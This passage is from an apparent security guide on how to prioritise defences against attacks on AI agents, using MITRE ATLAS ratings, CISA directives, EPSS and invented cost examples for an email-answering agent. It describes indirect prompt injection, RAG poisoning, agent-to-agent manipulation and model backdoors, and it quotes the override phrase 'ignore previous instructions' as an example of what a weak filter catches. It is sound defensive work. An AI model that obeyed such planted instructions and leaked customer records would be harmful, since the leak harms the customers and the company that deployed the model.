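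The method also assumes that recent techniques have the same prospects as older ones. This is doubtful for AI because the older techniques in the table above were first aimed at small classifiers, while the newer ones target assistants that millions of people use. If attackers now adopt techniques faster, a curve based on the older ones will overestimate the delay.

Undetected attacks cause another error in the same direction. The calculation measures the time to the first *recorded* use, so it counts a technique that attackers have used unnoticed as not yet used. Kaplan-Meier corrects for techniques that haven't had an incident yet, but not for a low chance that incidents get recorded.

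For the five real techniques, the method gives a median of 114 months, almost four times the 29 months from the completed delays. That isn't a forecast for the next attack on an AI agent, because these five were chosen for their well-documented histories rather than at random. A usable estimate would need dates for every technique in ATLAS, including the many with no incident, but MITRE doesn't record when researchers first demonstrated a technique.

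## Deciding what to do about techniques with no incident or no rating

Nobody can yet forecast when a demonstrated attack on AI will reach real use, so defenders have to set priorities on other grounds. Some first address attacks with recorded real-world use. Others rank attacks by the harm they could do, whether or not anyone has recorded an incident.

### Known use or possible harm

People who prioritize techniques already used in real attacks argue that defenders have limited time and that most published attacks are never used in practice. According to CyberScoop, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck thinks too many defenders and researchers spend time on flaws and unproven attack ideas that don't deserve it. VulnCheck sells data on which software flaws attackers use, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the advice is sensible. A real attack shows that an attacker who could have chosen other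 methods thought this one was worth the effort, whereas researchers can get credit for demonstrating attacks that no criminal would bother with.

People who prioritize techniques by potential harm argue that waiting for an incident means letting someone become the first victim. Waiting is reasonable if the first incident is likely to be small and public. It is a poor policy if attacks are unlikely to be recorded, because many companies may be hit before anyone hears of it. It is also a poor policy if the damage is permanent, as when a hospital's patient records are leaked.

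Potential harm isn't enough to assess a technique, because anyone can imagine almost any technique causing a disaster. The assessment also has to consider likelihood, which nobody knows for an attack with no incidents. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a score for AI risks that multiplies likelihood by impact and then adjusts for factors such as exposure and regulation. They based it on more than 1,200 cases in the AI Incident Database, so it has the least evidence to draw on for attacks with no recorded incident.

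### What software security does

People in ordinary software security have had the same argument for years, with far more data. A publicly known flaw in a product gets a CVE number. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of use by attackers, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker, to be listed.

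CISA counts a failed attempt to exploit a flaw as use, even against a honeypot, which is a decoy machine meant to attract attackers. It doesn't count scanning for the flaw, security research or published attack code. Its distinction is therefore close to MITRE's between Demonstrated and Realized.

Very few published flaws are known to have been exploited. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, according to Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*.

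The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws divided by the number of flaws published in the same six months, and some of the exploited flaws were older. The share of this year's flaws that attackers exploit may still rise, because they often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Much of the recent fall comes from the surge in discoveries, most of which researchers made with AI. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%.

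Even attack code is a weak sign of real use. VulnCheck (2026) found such code for more than 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025. CyberScoop reports that attackers used 422 of that year's flaws, so they used at most about 4% of the flaws that had attack code. The share is probably higher for flaws with working code, since much of the AI-generated code was fake or didn't run.

The lists of exploited flaws are incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its own decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a comparison of several lists, covers 3,135 exploited flaws. For 58% of them, the only evidence is second-hand reports, and another 32% have both second-hand reports and first-hand observation.

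A list of past attacks is also of limited use for predicting the next one. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates each day the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw in the next 30 days, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Model*. The SANS Internet Storm Center says a machine-learning model calculates the score from about 1,400 signals, including published attack code and data from the dark web.

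Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the latest version of EPSS, which covers more than 318,000 flaws, for 15 June 2026. The new version scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the others, compared with 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company argues that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone is wasteful, because a rule to fix every flaw with a severity of 7 or more out of 10 can cover over half of all published flaws.

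On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive to US government agencies that combines known use with possible harm. It sets deadlines according to whether attackers have used the flaw, whether the system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, lists the deadlines:

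| Exposed to the internet | Attack can be automatic | Attacker's control | Deadline with known use | Deadline without known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
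| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Known exploitation shortens the deadline in seven of the eight situations, and an agency never has more than 14 days to fix a flaw that attackers have used. But a flaw with no known exploitation can still have an earlier deadline than one that attackers have used. An agency has three days to fix an unexploited flaw if an automated attack could use it to take total control of an exposed system, but 14 days to fix a known exploited flaw that gives partial control of an internal system.

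### How much of this carries over to AI

A demonstration of an attack on AI is also weak evidence that a criminal will use it. But the 1.4% figure for software flaws doesn't apply to AI techniques, because a CVE is one mistake in one product, while a technique is a way of attacking that may exploit thousands of mistakes. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) matched 679 exploited flaws to ATT&CK techniques, and most of the matches were to a single technique, attacking an internet-facing program. MITRE rates 38% of ATLAS techniques as Realized, but that doesn't mean AI techniques are 27 times as likely as software flaws to be used.

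A version of EPSS for AI techniques would have almost no data to learn from. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of around 12,000 exploited flaws every month, while MITRE added four incidents to ATLAS in the first seven months of 2026.

AI techniques also rarely have the clear remedy that CISA requires for its list. Prompt injection, for example, can't be fixed with an update the way a software flaw can. Defenders can only make the attack harder or limit the damage, and they have to keep doing so.

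The comparison works best for the ordinary software around a model. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products. It saw attackers use two of them to get into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, where they stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. Neither flaw was on CISA's list when Garrity wrote. A team that runs such products should usually fix flaws like these before working on a technique that only researchers have used.

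Counts of how often attackers use each technique would be more useful than a list of flaws. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has collected such counts for ATT&CK in its Sightings project. The project analysed more than a million security events over 26 months so that defenders could start with the techniques seen most often.

The Center warns that its data cover only detected attacks. A technique can rise in the ranking because defenders got better at detecting it, even if attackers don't use it more. Security products generated most of the records, and nobody checked them by hand. Choosing which technique to record is also partly a matter of opinion. If an attacker logs in with a stolen account and runs a program through PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, one analyst may record the stolen account and another PowerShell.

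ATLAS has no counts like these. If someone collected them, missed attacks would probably distort them even more, because most companies have much less practice at spotting attacks on AI than at spotting stolen passwords.

### Tiers for hospitals

Rahi and colleagues applied the known-use approach to the techniques that threaten one industry. They identified 44 attacker groups, malware families and campaigns with a record of targeting healthcare. These had used 333 ATT&CK techniques, which the researchers sorted into tiers:

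| Tier | Rule | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | At least ten of the 44 use it; or at least six do and ATT&CK lists no more than two sources of data for detecting it; or it has a link to an exploited flaw associated with ransomware | 42 |
| 2, strategic | Three to nine of the 44 use it | 103 |
| 3, contextual | All others | 188 |

The rule for six users moves a technique up if it is hard to detect. This would make sense for AI too, since an attack that is hard to detect is more likely to be missing from the record. The tiers also suggest an obvious first job, which is to deploy the free detection rules that already exist for 12 of the 42 top techniques in Sigma, a common format for such rules. The researchers call these deployments "zero-cost", which is optimistic because someone has to handle the alerts.

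None of the 21 reconnaissance techniques, which attackers use to study a target before breaking in, reached the top two tiers. Rahi and colleagues tell hospitals not to treat this as a reason to ignore reconnaissance. Attackers leave few traces at that stage, so reports seldom connect a group with a particular method. ATLAS has the same gap for attacks that start with preparation on the attacker's own computers.

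Hospitals should check the borderline cases before they rely on the tiers. Three techniques in the published list of top priorities (Web Shell, Scheduled Task and LSASS Memory) don't meet the rules for tier 1, according to the figures listed beside them. The text and the table also give different counts for some techniques. Windows Command Shell, for example, has 11 users in one and 17 in the other, although either number puts it in tier 1.

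The study's extension to AI is less convincing. MITRE publishes 33 links between ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques, and the researchers matched the rest themselves. They conclude that the same attackers can reach hospitals' AI systems with the same methods. This is plausible, but a link between two catalogue entries doesn't show that any of the 44 has attacked a hospital's AI. The links do support the more modest point that detecting stolen accounts and malicious files helps protect AI systems as well as everything else.

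### A procedure for one technique

Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers customers' emails about their orders. Its security team wants to decide what to do about indirect prompt injection, which MITRE rates Demonstrated. The team could go through these steps:

1. Check that the system has what the attack needs. To steal customer records this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads text from strangers, can look up the records and can send messages out. This agent does all three. If one were missing, the team could write down the reason and stop. For example, a company that only uses a model on a provider's computers has no model file of its own for an attacker to tamper with, so it should ask the provider about that risk.

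2. Find the date and basis of the rating. The team should look up the technique's number in the current ATLAS file, read the case studies that include it, and check whether the systems resembled its own. It should also look for newer evidence. In this case it would find the hidden prompts that Unit 42 discovered on live websites, which show that people are already trying the technique.

3. Treat a blank as unknown. Many spreadsheets put empty cells at the bottom of a sorted list or count them as zero, which turns "nobody has rated this" into "this is safe". The team should enter a provisional level with a date and a reason. ATLAS has no separate technique for one agent manipulating another, for example, so the entry might read "provisionally Feasible, 5 December 2026, based on the Prompt Infection experiment".

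4. Test the attack safely. The team should use a copy of the agent with invented customers, a test mailbox, and keys that work nowhere else. It should give one invented customer a unique name, so that a leak is easy to spot. Each attack needs several runs, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project has written playbooks for such tests, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, and that MITRE plans to release the code.

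5. Estimate the harm from one success. This includes the cost of investigating, telling customers, paying compensation and losing business. The team should base the estimate on what its own agent can reach, because a famous attack on another company may have involved very different data.

6. Choose a control, or decide to accept the risk. Removing a feature is also an option, and sometimes the cheapest. Whatever the team chooses, it should repeat the test afterwards to see how many attacks still work.

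7. Name the event that will reopen the decision. It might be a first incident on a similar system, a change of model, or a new tool for the agent. The team should set a date as well, in case nobody notices the event. A monthly check for changed ratings is enough to keep up with ATLAS.

CISA's directive has a similar reopening rule. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that deadlines change with the facts, so taking a system off the internet can give an agency more time. For some of the most serious exploited flaws, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in. AI teams could also check for past attacks when a technique becomes Realized, because their old logs may contain one that nobody knew to look for.

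Some attacks, such as a backdoor in a model the company bought, are hard to test. For these, the team should estimate the chance of success as a range rather than leave it out, and rely more on limiting what the model can do.

### An example with numbers

A rating mainly helps a team estimate how likely someone is to attempt an attack. Even a Realized rating is weak evidence of whether the technique would work on this company's agent, but the team can test that directly.

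Let a be the number of attempts a year, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the cost of a success. The expected loss is then a × s × h a year. A control that prevents a share r of the successes and costs c a year pays for itself if:

a × s × h × r > c

All the figures in this example are invented. The email agent already has a filter for suspicious phrases, but 60% of the test attacks still succeed. A success would cost $1 million. The team could require an employee to approve any message that contains customer records, which would cost $30,000 a year in staff time and stop 80% of the successful attacks. The control breaks even at:

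a = 30,000 / (0.6 × 1,000,000 × 0.8) = 0.0625

That is one attempt every 16 years. The team can't know how many attempts will come, but it only has to judge whether they will come more often than that. They probably will, because many people already plant such prompts on websites, so the control is worth buying even though MITRE rates the technique only Demonstrated.

Now suppose the same company uses another model to screen suppliers' invoices for fakes. Evade AI Model, the technique for getting past it, is Realized. The company sees four attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000. A control with the same price and effectiveness would save only $3,200 a year:

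| | Prompt injection against the email agent | Fake invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence level | Demonstrated | Realized |
| Attempts a year | Unknown | 4 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 5% |
| Cost of a success | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $600,000 × attempts | $4,000 |
| Saving from the control | $480,000 × attempts | $3,200 |
| Attempts a year needed to justify $30,000 | 0.0625 | 37.5 |

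A team that always dealt with Realized techniques first would spend $30,000 to save $3,200 before it looked at the email agent. The fake invoices would still be worth dealing with if the control were cheap enough, since a check that worked equally well for $1,000 a year would save more than three times its price.

The break-even point depends much more on the estimated harm than on the success rate. If the 60% rate came from 30 successes in 50 tests, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 46% to 72%. That would move the break-even point only between one attempt in 12 years and one in 19. If a success instead cost $100,000, the control would need an attempt about every 19 months to break even.

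The tests may also be easier or harder than a real attack. An attacker may know tricks that the testers don't, and can try again. If each email independently had a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 99%. It is therefore better to count a series of tries by one attacker as a single attempt, and to let the testers try several times too.

Expected loss is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $10,000. A large bank might consider the two equally bad, but losing $1 million could bankrupt a small company. The small company could reasonably buy the control even if attempts were somewhat rarer than one every 16 years.

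### Controls that block many techniques

With so little evidence, a team can easily guess wrong about which technique attackers will use next. A wrong guess matters less if the control works against many techniques. Suppose there are five ways to make the email agent leak records, and the team expects an attempt with each only once in 50 years. Each attempt would again have a 60% chance of succeeding, and each success would cost $1 million. A $30,000 control that stopped 80% of successes from one technique would save $9,600 a year and not be worth its price. A control with the same price and effectiveness that covered all five would save $48,000 a year.

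Limiting an agent's permissions often helps against several attack techniques at once. If the agent can't send customer records outside the company without approval, it matters much less whether the malicious instruction came from an email, a web page, a poisoned document or the agent's memory. The limit also helps against versions of the attack that nobody has published.

SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* quotes a similar argument about ordinary software. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells products for managing access rights, says that "you can't patch everything", but that organisations can limit the damage from a successful attack by removing rights that people and programs don't need. The argument is good despite his company's commercial interest, and it applies especially well to AI agents because their main weakness has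 no patch.

Permission limits don't stop every attack. In the Postmark theft, the malicious code added the attacker's address after the agent had called the tool, so an employee who approved the agent's message would have noticed nothing. The company would have needed to check the package or monitor its outgoing email. Employees who see a hundred requests a day may also start to approve them without reading, and approval would then stop far fewer than 80% of attacks.

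### Why coverage charts mislead

Many security teams report their progress on a chart of techniques, with green for those they cover and red for those they don't. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that two organisations can both show a technique in green and have very different defences against it. A team may colour a technique green because one detection rule is labelled with it, even though attackers can use the technique in ways the rule misses.

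Feffer's example is a scheduled task in Windows, which attackers use to make a program run at a chosen time. They can create one with PowerShell, from the command line, or by changing the registry, where Windows stores its settings. Feffer calls each method an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team can detect two, the team should report 2/8 rather than just "covered".

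She also recommends measuring what she calls a detection's robustness (how hard it is to avoid) and precision (how well it separates attacks from normal activity). For the email agent, a filter that looks for "ignore previous instructions" has poor robustness, because the attacker can use other words. An alert for every email the agent sends with an attachment would be harder to avoid but would have poor precision, because many of those emails are legitimate.

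The Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined Windows detections against the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. It found that high coverage of techniques can hide the fact that a team misses some ways of carrying them out, or that its detections are easy to evade or raise many false alarms.

A chart of ATLAS techniques has an extra problem, because the catalogue's entries differ widely in evidence and relevance. Forty-nine of the 178 entries apply only to the ordinary computing environment. A company with good general security could colour all 49 green and report 28% coverage without having done anything to protect its AI. Another company could cover 170 entries and still be at serious risk if its agent was most exposed to the other eight.

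A useful table would leave out techniques that can't affect the organisation and add columns for the evidence, the tests and the harm. Here is an invented version for the company with the email agent, before it buys the new control:

| Technique | Control in place | Evidence level in December 2026 | Implementations tested | Successful test attacks | Cost of a success | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
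| Indirect prompt injection | Phrase filter | Demonstrated | 2/8 | 30 of 50 | $1,000,000 | The agent gets a new tool |
| Evade AI Model | Invoice screening | Realized | 3/4 | 5 of 100 | $20,000 | A fake invoice gets through |
| RAG Poisoning | Staff review new documents | Demonstrated | 0/3 | No test yet | Unknown | Customers can add documents |
| Messages between agents | None | Provisionally Feasible | 0/2 | No test yet | $50,000 | Someone reports an incident |

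An ordinary chart would show three of these four techniques in green, or 75% coverage. The table shows that most test attacks using one of the three get through, and that nobody has tested another. The eight implementations for prompt injection are the places where the agent might read a hidden instruction, such as an attachment, a calendar invitation or a shared document. If the tests covered only the email's text and its attachments, the 60% doesn't cover the other six. A manager who wants a single number could use the share of relevant techniques the team has tested in the past year, which here is half.
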